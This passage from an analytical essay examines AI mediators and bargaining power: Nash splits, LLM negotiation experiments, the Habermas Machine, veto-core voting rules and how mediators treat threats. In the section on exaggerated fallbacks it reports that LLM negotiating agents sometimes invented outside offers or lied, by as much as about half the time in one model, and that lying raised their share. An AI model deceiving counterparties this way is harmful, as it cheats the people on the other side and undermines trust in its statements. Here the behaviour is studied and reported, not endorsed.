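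AgentMediation didn't vary the parties' fallbacks either, and none of its measures records how much each party got. Its satisfaction score is an average across the parties, so a very lopsided deal could score the same as an even one. The AI may also be weaker on fairness. Legal experts compared 20 simulated mediations with versions written by other experts, and on most of the 18 criteria they usually saw no difference. The human versions did best on awareness of fairness, winning five comparisons to the AI's two, with 13 ties, but 20 cases are too few to prove much.

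The simulated mediator would also have been a poor substitute for Split-Up, because a mediator that misses the relevant law can't give people a reliable legal baseline. Even with the database, DeepSeek-V3 found only 36% of the legal provisions that human experts had cited. Current models would probably do better.

### Do language models notice who is stronger?

A mediator must recognise bargaining power to reflect or ignore it on purpose. The closest evidence on whether AI can do this comes from models that bargain for one side, and the results have changed as models have improved.

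*LLM Rationalis?* (December 2025) studies a house sale in which the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The researchers gave one side or both a strong alternative and plenty of time, or a weak alternative and a deadline. The table shows the median price when the prompt also described the house.

| Model, playing both sides | Strong seller | Weak seller |
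|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one. Three of the models proposed the same price for both, and the fourth proposed a higher price for the weak seller.

These results call for some caution. The models were small even for their time. The human players, who typically settled at $230,000, played only the version in which neither side was desperate, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would have adjusted to desperation. The price limits stayed the same throughout, so a model that based its offers only on its own limit would not have changed them.

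Newer models seem to respond to leverage more sensibly. In the August 2026 experiments by Liang and Xu, the split depended mostly on the agents' patience, and more capable models captured more of the possible gains. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on negotiation exercises from a business school. Most models almost never accepted less than their fallback, and even the worst, ERNIE-4.5, did so only about 5% of the time. But the researchers had already excluded models that couldn't walk away from a bad deal in a trial run, and they didn't test whether the same model would ask for more if its fallback improved.

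So the December finding probably doesn't describe today's best models. It is also weak evidence about mediation, where the model has no side to win for. An agent that ignores its client's strong fallback is bargaining badly, but a mediator may be designed to ignore it. The danger is that a mediator might ignore fallbacks by accident and propose 50/50 in case 2 without predicting that the retailer would refuse.

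Some AI mediators avoid the issue by proposing no terms. In two studies, *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* found that people whom its AI prepared for a roommate dispute rated their preparation about as highly as those prepared by professional mediators. But preparation, like reality testing, may affect the terms the parties reach.

### Exaggerated fallbacks and false priorities

A mediator that does notice power has to rely largely on what the parties say about it. The agents in these experiments sometimes invented alternatives. In one set of house negotiations in *LLM Rationalis?*, o4-mini made up a fallback 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. Zhu and colleagues found that models often lied more when negotiating only a price, perhaps because the other side can't check a claim about an outside offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in about 50% of price-only negotiations and 23%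 of those with several issues. When only one agent lied, its share of the gains was about three percentage points higher on average.

When a reader asked about this, Clarke answered that a party could get a better deal by overstating its fallback, but would risk losing the deal. He claimed only that the system tends to favor honesty, not that honesty is always the best strategy.

That risk limits how much people exaggerate, but it doesn't stop them. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed the problem in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). In the retailer's terms, each side reports a fallback to the mediator. If the reports add up to more than 100, there is no deal. Otherwise the mediator gives each side its reported fallback and half of what remains. Each side knows its own fallback but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100.

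In the best-known equilibrium of this model, a party whose true fallback is *f* reports

25 + ⅔*f*.

The retailer in case 1 therefore reports 51.7 instead of 40, and the supplier reports 31.7 instead of 10. The supplier exaggerates more because it has more to gain from a deal in which it looks stronger. If instead only one side exaggerates and the other is honest, the same reasoning leads that side to report 33.3 + ⅔*f*. The mediator then proposes these divisions:

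| Who exaggerates | Case 1 (retailer / supplier) | Case 2 (retailer / supplier) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 65 / 35 | 75 / 25 |
| Both | 60 / 40 | 66.7 / 33.3 |
| Only the retailer | 75 / 25 | 81.7 / 18.3 |
| Only the supplier | 50 / 50 | 60 / 40 |

If both exaggerate, the stronger party gets less than it would if both were honest. This might make the rule fairer, but it also prevents some worthwhile deals. If the retailer's fallback were 70 and the supplier's were still 10, a deal would be worth 20 more than no deal. But their exaggerated fallbacks would add up to 103.3, more than the 100 available, and the talks would fail. In this model, 44% of the deals worth making fail, although they are the least valuable ones and account for only about 16% of the possible gains.

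A better formula can't completely solve this. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side has private information of this kind, no voluntary procedure can both make honesty the best strategy and achieve every worthwhile deal, unless an outsider adds money. A mediator can still ask for evidence, though the supplier may find it harder to provide. A written offer from another brand would prove much of the retailer's fallback, while the supplier would have to document what it could earn at markets next year.

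Nash's formula ignores how strongly people state their preferences, as one reader of the Mediator.ai thread pointed out to another who had predicted that the more demanding person would always win. But a party can still change the proposal by lying about which things matter most to them.

Suppose a brother and sister are dividing shares in a farm and a shop, and neither gets anything without an agreement. The sister values the whole farm at 60 and the whole shop at 40, and the brother values them the other way round. If both are honest, Nash's rule gives her the farm and him the shop, so each ends up with 60. If she instead claims to value the farm at 45 and the shop at 55, she still gets the farm, because 45 is more than the brother's 40. But the rule also gives her 9% of the shop, to compensate her for getting the asset she claims to value less. By their true values, she now has 63.6 and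 he has 54.5.

An AI interviewer might catch some of these lies by asking the same question in several ways. But a party can ask its own AI how to answer.

### Unequal AI assistance

The table of exaggerated reports also shows that a party can lose out when only the other side has a good adviser. If the supplier answers the mediator's questions honestly while the retailer's assistant works out the most profitable lie, the supplier gets 25 in case 1 instead of 35. A mediator that calculates its proposal from fallbacks should, in theory, make bargaining skill irrelevant, but in practice skill still matters when the parties answer the mediator's questions.

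Without a mediator, a better AI assistant can clearly affect the price. In one of Zhu and colleagues' exercises, GPT-5 bargained over a property with business students who had just finished a negotiation course, and the students got 40% of the gains. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students got 54%, a lead small enough to be chance. Stronger models have since appeared, so someone bargaining alone against a current one may do worse.

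A weaker assistant can also cost a party money. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) matched DeepSeek-R1 against weaker models in consumer purchases and found that buyers using the weaker models paid about 2% more than buyers did when both sides used DeepSeek-R1. A 2% difference can matter because a party's gain from a deal is often a small part of the price. On a $230,000 house, 2% is $4,600, nearly half of the $10,000 that the buyer and seller in *LLM Rationalis?* had to divide.

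AI may also help people who negotiate for themselves. The research podcast *AI meets Negotiation Expertise* reports on simulations with 120 experienced negotiators. When only one side could use a language model, buyers gained 48% more than their counterparts and sellers 41% more. When both sides used one effectively, their joint gains were 84% higher than in ordinary negotiations. These effects are very large, and other simulations might not reproduce them. If they are even roughly right, giving both sides an assistant cancels one side's advantage and also gives them more to share.

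Eidenmüller expects large businesses to keep the upper hand in negotiations that use AI, because their more sophisticated systems will handle the final stage of each negotiation better. He expects this even though AI could, in theory, give everyone better information and make bargaining cheaper, which should lead to quick and fair agreements.

AI agents may instead reduce imbalances of power. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that people with better agents may come to dominate those with worse ones, but leaves open whether this would be worse than existing inequality. Online platforms already have enormous power over their users, and an agent that works for the user could reduce it. A supplier that could never afford a lawyer may gain more from a mediocre assistant than the retailer gains from replacing its lawyers with an excellent assistant.

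The paper discusses others' proposals to guarantee everyone a basic agent and to certify agents' abilities so that people can have theirs deal only with similarly capable agents. It argues that neither is likely to solve the problem easily. Matching would be especially awkward for the supplier, which needs a deal with this retailer even if the retailer's agent is better than its own.

A mediation service could give both parties the same assistant for the interview. This would be cheap and would help a supplier that had none. But the retailer could still consult a better system privately before answering, and the mediator couldn't tell. Requiring evidence for each claimed fallback would protect the supplier better, because even a stronger assistant can't produce a signed copy of an offer that was never made, except by forgery.

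## Whose views count when an AI drafts a group's common position?

A mediator can ask the retailer for a signed offer because the retailer's power comes from an alternative it could take. Members of a citizens' assembly or a school board who are writing a joint statement seldom have such an alternative, so a member who dislikes the text usually has to live with whatever the group does next. Power in such a group comes mainly from numbers, from voice (how fully and persuasively people can express their views) and from control of the agenda, which includes the question and the drafts the group chooses from.

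### The average member or the unhappiest one?

DeepMind built an early AI system for drafting common positions. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups of people in Britain to write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model turned each group's opinions into 16 candidate statements. A second model, the reward model, predicted how strongly each member would agree with each candidate. A formula combined these predictions into a group score, and the system kept the candidate with the highest score.

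The formula has one adjustable number, α, which determines how much extra weight the least satisfied members get. If the members' predicted levels of agreement are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the group's score is

[(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α))/*n*]^(1/(1−α)).

At α = 0, this is the average score. As α approaches 1, it approaches the *n*th root of the product of everyone's scores. For very large α, it is close to the lowest score in the group, so the system follows the maximin rule.

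Suppose five people are discussing speed limits and the model has written six drafts, ranging from draft 1 (lower the limit everywhere) to draft 6 (lower it nowhere). Three people want lower limits and give drafts 1 to 6 scores of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The other two give the reverse scores. The table shows which draft each version of the formula picks, both in this case and if one of the two dissenters changes sides.

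| Formula | Three against two | Four against one |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Draft 1 | Draft 1 |
| Highest product | Draft 3 | Draft 1 |
| Highest minimum | Draft 3 or 4 | Draft 3 or 4 |

The average gives the majority everything it wants. The minimum gives a single dissenter as much influence as the other four together, because it doesn't depend on how many people hold each view. The product is Nash's formula with every fallback set to zero, and it gives a larger faction more influence because each member adds a factor.

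In the experiment, however, changing the formula made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues had people rate statements chosen by all three versions, and neither the group's average rating nor its lowest rating changed as expected. In the only comparison that chance could not easily explain, the least satisfied member did better under the average formula than under the minimum formula, which was meant to help that member.

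They suspect that choosing the highest average already helps dissenters. This makes sense if people give very low marks to statements they hate, because the average then favours compromises too. Another possible reason is that the model mostly wrote compromises. If it had written only drafts 3 and 4 in the example, no formula could have chosen draft 1. A designer who wants to protect minorities may therefore achieve little by adjusting the formula alone.

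### The Habermas Machine

The successor to this system is the best-known AI mediator for groups. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people can reach agreement through reasoned discussion. It works as follows:

1. Each member of a group, usually of five people, privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
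2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements based on these opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this process to produce several winners.
5. The members rank these winners themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the chosen statement. The system uses the critiques to write new candidates, and the members rank the new winners.

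The Schulze method compares drafts two at a time. If a majority prefers one draft to each of the others, that draft wins. Otherwise, the method compares chains of pairwise victories.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that scores have to be comparable between people, and that people may gain by exaggerating them. Rankings avoid both problems, which also arise in bargaining, but with rankings a majority that barely cares can outvote a minority that cares a great deal.

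The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one of them, 75 groups compared the AI's statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the AI's 56% of the time. The human mediators were participants, not professionals, and could earn a bonus for writing the statement their group liked best. Neither they nor the AI could revise their statements in response to critiques. Outside judges rated the AI's statements as clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but their ratings did not reliably differ on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

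### What happened to minorities?

To find out whose opinions shaped the group statements, Tessler and colleagues used software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. They used these numbers to place each opinion and each group statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. They then calculated which mix of majority and minority opinions best matched the group statement's position.

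Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which matched the minority's average share of the group (29%). The weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements that followed the group's critiques, probably because the first statement appealed to the majority and left the minority with more to criticize. Members preferred the revised statement to the first about two thirds of the time.

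This is encouraging, but the measure only shows which way a text leans. A statement could move towards the minority by acknowledging its worries while still recommending what the majority wants.

People's own opinions tended to move in the other direction, toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. This drift is striking because majorities would tend to shrink if everyone were equally likely to change sides, since they have more members to lose. A minority could therefore gain influence over the text while losing supporters.

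Groups that saw more drafts favouring the majority did not move further towards it. This suggests that the AI did not cause the drift by showing people too many of these drafts, which could have been a problem. Conformity does not seem to explain the drift either. A group statement suggests what most of the others think, but in a separate test, members who read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation could also see where the majority stood, and their groups came no closer to agreement. Reading a well-written compromise seems to have persuaded people in a way that reading the separate opinions did not.

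The drift does not always favour the side that starts out ahead, either. Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, a narrow majority. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. They found no sign that slanted AI statements had caused these changes, although the assembly was too small to rule out a modest effect.

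### Giving minorities a veto

An average weight of 0.36 does not guarantee anything to a particular minority in a particular group. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that the Schulze method is unsuitable for finding common ground because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else. In the speed-limit example, the method picks draft 1 whether the group splits three to two or four to one. Draft 1 is defensible as the majority's choice, but it is odd to call it common ground in the three-to-two split, where two of the five people like it least.

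They propose a standard that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition can block a draft if its members all prefer a large enough set of other drafts. The smaller the coalition, the larger this set must be:

share of drafts they all prefer > 1 − coalition's share of the members.

To block a draft, a coalition with 40% of the members must therefore prefer more than 60% of the drafts to it, while one with 10% must prefer more than 90%. The drafts that no coalition can block make up the *proportional veto core*.

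In the group of three against two, the minority has 40% of the members, so it can block a draft if it prefers more than 60% of the drafts to it. It can block draft 1, because it prefers five of the six drafts (83%), and draft 2, because it prefers four (67%). It can't block draft 3, because it prefers only three (50%). The majority has 60% of the members and needs to prefer more than 40% of the drafts, so it can block drafts 4, 5 and 6, which leaves only draft 3.

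A simple voting rule, *vote by veto*, leads to the same result. When there is one more draft than there are voters, each voter in turn strikes out the remaining draft they like least:

| | Three against two | Four against one |
|---|---|---|
| Majority strikes out | 6, 5, 4 | 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Minority strikes out | 1, 2 | 1 |
| Draft left | 3 | 2 |

The order of the voters makes no difference here. Vote by veto still gives the larger faction a draft closer to what it wants, and its advantage grows with its size, but a slim majority can no longer get everything it wants.

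Chooi and colleagues also give a higher-stakes example, in which a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insulting one. The Schulze method selects the insulting statement. Under the proportional veto core, any group with more than 1% of the members can block it if they all prefer the neutral statements.

### How much difference does the veto make?

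To compare voting rules, Chooi and colleagues had an AI model play 100 voters with different backgrounds, write a statement for each one and rank all 100 statements from each voter's point of view. The researchers gave each rule only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, then measured the chosen statement's shortfall. The shortfall is how much the blocking threshold would have to rise before no coalition of the 100 voters could block the statement, so zero is ideal. In the example with three against two, draft 1 has a shortfall of 0.83 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.23.

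The Schulze method did worst on abortion, where its average shortfall was 0.011, or about one percentage point, compared with 0.001 for a version of the veto rule. On the other five topics, the Schulze method's shortfall was 0.003 or 0.004. The veto rule was clearly better, but even the Schulze method's largest average shortfall was far smaller than the 0.23 of draft 1. Choosing the statement with the most first-place votes was much worse, with a shortfall of 0.087 on abortion, and did worse than choosing a statement at random.

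The Schulze method's small shortfall fits the evidence from the Habermas Machine, whose statements gave minorities reasonable weight on average despite its voting rule. The main argument for the veto is that it protects minorities in unusual groups, where they could still be given too little weight even if the average is reasonable.

The researchers also tested having a GPT model write a common-ground statement without a vote. The table shows the average shortfalls on abortion for a mixed population and for an all-conservative one.

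| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| GPT, told only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| GPT, shown 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 |
| GPT, given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| Random statement | 0.061 | 0.175 |

With mixed voters, the model's proposed common ground was about as good as the Schulze method's. With conservative voters, its proposal did worse than a random statement unless the model had descriptions of the voters. Chooi and colleagues had predicted such a problem because developers train models to suit the general population. An organisation whose members differ from that population should therefore be wary of asking a chatbot to summarise what they agree on. The voters were simulated, though, so the experiment shows how well a model's compromises suit its own simulation of conservatives, and real conservatives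 might react differently.

The paper also proves that a group can find a statement with a small shortfall by sampling drafts and voters at random, and that the number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the population. But by the paper's formula, a group would need about 10,800 drafts to be 95% sure of a shortfall no greater than 0.1, and early voters would have to pick their least favourite from thousands. In practice, a model would have to answer for the voters, or the group would have to rely on smaller samples, which worked well in the simulations.

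### When a model votes on people's behalf

The Habermas Machine already uses a model's predictions in place of people's votes when it narrows down the candidate statements. Each person's predicted ranking counts equally, but some predictions may be less accurate than others. Tessler, Evans and colleagues compare this to an election in which some voters get a confusing ballot. They warn that the predictions may be wrong for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. If they are, someone who writes well has more influence even though the voting rule treats everyone the same.

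To test what happens when people have no say at all, Bakker and colleagues secretly left out one or two of the five opinions when their system wrote some of its statements. The people left out rated those statements about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than the people whose opinions were used. Both groups rated the quality of the writing about the same, so those left out seem to have noticed that the content suited them less. The difference was modest, presumably because other members often shared their views, and would probably be larger for someone with an unusual view.

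The same researchers worried that confident or authoritative writers might gain influence, which could worsen existing inequalities between social groups. They presented this as a risk but did not test it. One could test it by having people write the same opinion once confidently and once hesitantly, then checking whether the group's statement changes.

Some remedies are fairly simple. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing people how the model expects them to rank the drafts, so they can correct its predictions. The model could also ask a clarifying question when it is unsure, or help people express their views before the discussion starts. People who find writing hard would benefit most from such help, but they would also be the easiest to steer, since they may be reluctant to reject a fluent version of what they meant.

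People may also misrepresent their views on purpose. The Habermas Machine assumes that everyone is sincere, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues say it is hard to predict what would happen if they were not. Members of organised groups could share their experiences to learn which opinions or critiques change the text most. A minority might, for instance, exaggerate its objections, since critiques seem to increase its weight.

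### Who writes the drafts?

A voting rule can select only from the drafts available. If the model in the speed-limit example had written six variations on drafts 1 and 2, the minority could have used both its vetoes and still ended up with something close to what the majority wanted. The veto core guarantees each coalition influence over which available draft is chosen, so whoever controls the drafts also determines how much a coalition can gain from that influence.

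Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest, among other options, picking members at random and having the model write a statement from each one's point of view, as in their simulations. Each faction then gets drafts roughly in proportion to its size. The Habermas Machine has no such safeguard. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, its designers ensured only that it would not suggest the same candidate twice. If it shows the group four winners, each chosen from 16 candidates, it has discarded 60 drafts that nobody in the group has seen.

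The choice of question matters as much as the drafting. In the Habermas Machine experiments, a language model generated questions from examples the researchers had written, and the researchers then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that this lets an AI and a few designers decide what counts as political. The examples included whether horoscopes are good for people to read, but could have included the regulation of large technology companies. He acknowledges that generating questions is not strictly part of the Habermas Machine, and that a group could use the tool on its own questions. His objection is therefore stronger against the experiments than against the tool, though any organisation using it still has to decide who chooses the question.

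Larger groups create another kind of agenda power. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. People could check the statements at every level, which is an advantage over feeding 1,000 opinions into one model.

But the seating plan could decide the outcome. If the majority's view prevailed at every stage, a view could win with only 216 supporters out of 1,000, seated six to a table at six tables in each of six clusters. A view with 400 supporters would lose at every table if they were spread evenly, four to a table. Gerrymandering works the same way in elections. Random seating would make it unlikely that such a small group wins, but more likely that a large minority loses everywhere, so a rule that protects minorities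 at each table matters more when the AI combines groups in stages.

### Should numbers count in deliberation?

Political theorists often argue that deliberation should exclude some kinds of power. In *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy*, Jane Mansbridge and colleagues (2010) allow people to argue for their own interests, but hold that ideal deliberation involves no coercive power, such as threats or force. They think democracies also need votes, because talking doesn't always lead to agreement. But they see voting as a complement to deliberation, not a part of it, because a vote lets some people impose a decision on others.

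By this standard, the retailer could explain what it needs from a deal but could not threaten to have the supplier shut out of the markets. The Habermas Machine meets part of the standard easily. People write in private and never meet, so they can't intimidate each other during the discussion. But it chooses statements by simulating a vote, which gives weight to how many people hold a view, regardless of how good their reasons are.

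This may be less of a problem if the vote only selects a draft for people to criticise. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that the system should not produce binding policies and that people must remain free to reject what it proposes. At that stage, an outvoted minority has lost only the choice of draft. But if a government then cites the statement as the will of the people, the vote has had a political effect its designers did not intend.

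Excluding threats from the discussion also doesn't remove them from politics. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object that deliberative approaches tend to assume away the organised factions that compete for power. For example, a landlords' association and a tenants' union might endorse the same statement on rents and then resume lobbying with very different budgets.

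### Does the machine mistake agreement for deliberation?

Several critics think the Habermas Machine leaves out the most valuable part of deliberation. Palomo Hernández points out that participants work alone, writing opinions and critiques and evaluating statements, so they never have to justify a view to someone who disagrees. He also thinks its designers misread Habermas, who held that people should be open to agreement but did not think discussion had to end in it. A discussion can succeed by showing that two positions are irreconcilable, but that result would be a failure for a machine built to produce agreement.

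In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Alessandro Volpe accepts that AI can help deliberation, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it is morally inclusive. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), he argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in working out their views together.

These objections matter for bargaining power because a weak group's main leverage is often its ability to withhold agreement. A minority that can't win a vote can still prevent others from truthfully claiming that everyone agrees. If an AI finds wording vague enough for everyone to endorse, the minority gives up that leverage and may get little in return.

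Tessler, Evans and colleagues offer a partial answer by defining common ground so that it can include a statement that the group agrees on one thing but disagrees on another, which could serve as the agenda for a later discussion or vote. This would let a minority put its dissent on record. But it works only if the system writes such statements, and one that selects for endorsement might produce bland ones instead, a danger the researchers acknowledge for large groups.

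They also cite surveys from the earlier experiments, in which participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is some evidence against the worry that the process forces consensus. But people can feel influential when they aren't, and nothing important depended on these discussions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues themselves ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

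Another objection is that participants may have trusted the system because they saw it as objective, as the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggested in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's summary of their argument, *Letter in Science (2025)*, this trust may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model. The participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but they might have felt differently if they had also known that another voting rule could have chosen a statement closer to the minority's view.

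Henrik Skaug Sætra similarly argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that people who believe a statement is neutral may examine it less critically. Researchers could test this by giving people identical statements labelled as written by a human or an AI, and by explaining the voting rule to only some participants.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues agree that designers should explain how the system works, mainly so that people who distrust algorithms will accept it. Cohen and Kugelberg worry that people may trust the system too much. Designers could address both problems with a clear explanation, but only if they acknowledge that the choice of voting rule favours some people over others.

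### Trials between groups with unequal power

Most of these experiments involved members of the public with different opinions, and none deliberately brought together a powerful group and a weak one. A few other projects come closer to doing so.

In *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates*, Rafik Hadfi and colleagues (2023) had 240 Afghans discuss the fall of Kabul online, with an AI agent added to some of the debates. They counted the issues, ideas and arguments that men and women contributed. Women in particular offered more ideas and seemed less inhibited when talking only with other women or with the agent. This is useful evidence about who speaks up, but the researchers did not test whether women's contributions changed what a group decided.

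In *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders*, Andrew Konya and colleagues (2025) describe the most relevant trial, which took place during a war. From April to July 2024, they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace and about 138 peacebuilders, including Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. The process combined online dialogues, language models and *bridging-based ranking*, which favours statements with support on every side over those with the most support overall. At least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with each of the resulting joint statements, which included demands to world leaders.

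Bridging-based ranking removes the advantage a side gets from having more participants. Suppose 100 people from one side and 38 from the other take part. A statement supported by 95% of the larger side and 20% of the smaller side would have 74% support overall, but it would rank low because so few people on the smaller side support it. Numbers still count within each side, so the ranking may not protect a small group, such as the participants from Gaza, unless the organisers treat it as a side of its own.

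The participants already worked for peace, so the 84% is weak evidence of how other Israelis and Palestinians would have responded. It also measures only whether people agreed with the statements, not how much each side gave up to reach them. Suppose 90% of both sides would accept a call for more dialogue, while 85% of both would accept a call for specific changes that the weaker side badly needs. A system that selects only for the highest agreement on each side would choose the call for dialogue.

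## Can a mediator count some kinds of power and not others?

A mediator between two firms can count some kinds of power and not others, for instance a party's alternatives but not its threats. Bridging-based ranking is similarly selective, since it disregards which side has more participants.

### Taking threats out of the baseline

Suppose the supplier in case 1 could earn 30 at the markets, but its fallback is only 10 because the retailer has threatened to have it shut out of the best ones. A mediator that takes the fallbacks as they stand proposes 65/35. A mediator that ignores the threat starts from fallbacks of 40 and 30, which leaves a surplus of 30, and proposes 55/45. The retailer still gets 15 more than it could earn with the other brand.

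The same thing happens with other numbers. Each side gets what it would have without the threat plus half of the surplus that then remains, so both gain whenever a deal would be worth making without the threat. Gauthier excluded coercion from his baseline on moral grounds, but this is also a practical reason to exclude it.

Ignoring walk-away power is riskier. For every dollar the mediator leaves out of the retailer's fallback, the retailer's share drops by 50 cents. When its full fallback is counted, the retailer gains half the surplus from the deal, so it will refuse if the mediator leaves out more than the surplus. In case 1 the surplus is 50, and the mediator could disregard the other brand completely. In case 2 the surplus is 30, so the mediator can disregard at most 30 of the retailer's fallback of 60.

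A mediator can safely ignore the retailer's threat only if carrying it out wouldn't benefit the retailer. If shutting the supplier out also brought the retailer new customers and raised its fallback to 60, the retailer would refuse a 55/45 split. It may also refuse if it expects to get 65 by using the threat in further haggling.

If threats do count, a party can end up worse off than if nobody had bargained. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies compromises between agents that don't negotiate, shows that this can happen under Nash's solution. Suppose the retailer threatens a string of lawsuits that would leave the supplier with a loss of 20. Splitting the surplus then gives the retailer 80 and the supplier 20, less than the 30 the supplier could have earned if it had never met the retailer.

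But removing threats doesn't always help the poorer side. The second hot-dog vendor gets $340 a day if its threat to spread a rumour counts, and $240 if it doesn't.

It also doesn't stop the retailer from carrying out its threat if the talks fail. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, try to make carrying out a threat harmless to its target. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 as if it were just as bad for him as the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob loses nothing if she does it. With an agent like this, the supplier would keep its 30 if the talks failed, but the threat would still influence the terms of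 a deal, so the supplier might still end up with 35.

The researchers tested four ways of giving language models such a goal, using 101 scenarios. Just telling the model to adopt the goal worked much less well than fine-tuning it or using a three-step procedure. In that procedure, the model detects the substitute threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and then responds to the translation without seeing the original. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, a very old model. A more lasting difficulty is that the retailer has to believe the agent really cares about burned money.

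### What counts as a threat?

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a threat as a harmful act that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. This suggests testing whether a party would still carry out the act if doing so couldn't affect the deal. The retailer would still stock another brand, but it wouldn't have the supplier shut out of the markets. The test is useful, but a party can get around it. If the retailer bought some competing market stalls, it would have a business reason to keep the supplier out.

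The test also gives a doubtful answer about strikes. Suppose an employer and its workers are dividing 100. Without a deal, the employer could earn 50 with replacements and the workers could earn 20 in other jobs, so splitting the surplus equally gives 65/35. If a strike would stop production and leave each side with 10, the same method gives 50/50. The workers wouldn't strike if it had no effect on their pay, so the test excludes the strike and costs them 15. But they are only withholding their own labour, much as the retailer withholds its shelves. It seems better for a mediator to count threats to withhold one's own labour or property, such as a walkout, but not threats to damage someone else's property, such as sabotage. Pickets that keep replacements out are harder to classify, and the mediator should probably follow the local law on them.

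A refusal to deal can also put heavy pressure on someone. In the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd*, a small family-owned travel agency depended on selling one airline's tickets. The airline refused to give the agency a new contract unless it waived its claims for unpaid commission under the old one. According to the legal site JD Supra, the court found that the airline had exploited its monopoly but had not used "reprehensible means", so the waiver stood.

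A mediator could be stricter than the court without ignoring the airline's right to refuse. Suppose the retailer in case 1 owes the supplier 20 from last year and won't renew unless the supplier forgives the debt. The mediator can propose a 65/35 split of the new contract and treat the debt as payable with or without a deal. After paying the debt, the retailer would have 45, which is more than the 40 it would have if it left and never paid.

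With threats to sue, the mediator also has to look at what the party is demanding. vLex's *The Final Word On Lawful Act Duress?* quotes an English judgment on blackmail, which often involves a threat to do something lawful, such as reporting a crime. The blackmailer has to justify "not the threat, but the demand". Suppose a trial costs each side $20,000. Someone with a 10% chance of winning $100,000 would lose $10,000 on average by suing, so the test of what a party would do anyway excludes this threat. But the test also excludes a threat from someone who is plainly owed $15,000 and certain to win it, because the trial would cost more than the award. So the mediator also has to assess the merits of a lawsuit, which some existing tools do by predicting judgments.

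Alternatives that rest on past injustice are harder still, because the party really has them. Suppose the retailer's other brand uses recipes stolen from the supplier. If the theft accounts for 15 of the brand's value of 40 in case 1, leaving that out gives a 57.5/42.5 split, and the retailer accepts. If it accounts for 40 of the 60 in case 2, leaving that out gives a 55/45 split, and the retailer walks away. An AI mediator would also struggle to find out who stole what. Unless the parties agree on the facts or a court has ruled, it may be better to leave the theft to a separate claim for compensation.

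Sometimes the mediator could remove a source of power before the talks start. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz give an invented example in which one party's AI agent can use a market-price tool that shifts bargaining power towards that party. With the tool, each party gets a payoff of 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the party that had it gets 3.85 and the other gets 4.62. The ban raises the total, but the party that had the tool would refuse the ban unless the other party shared a little of its gain.

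### Guaranteeing a minimum

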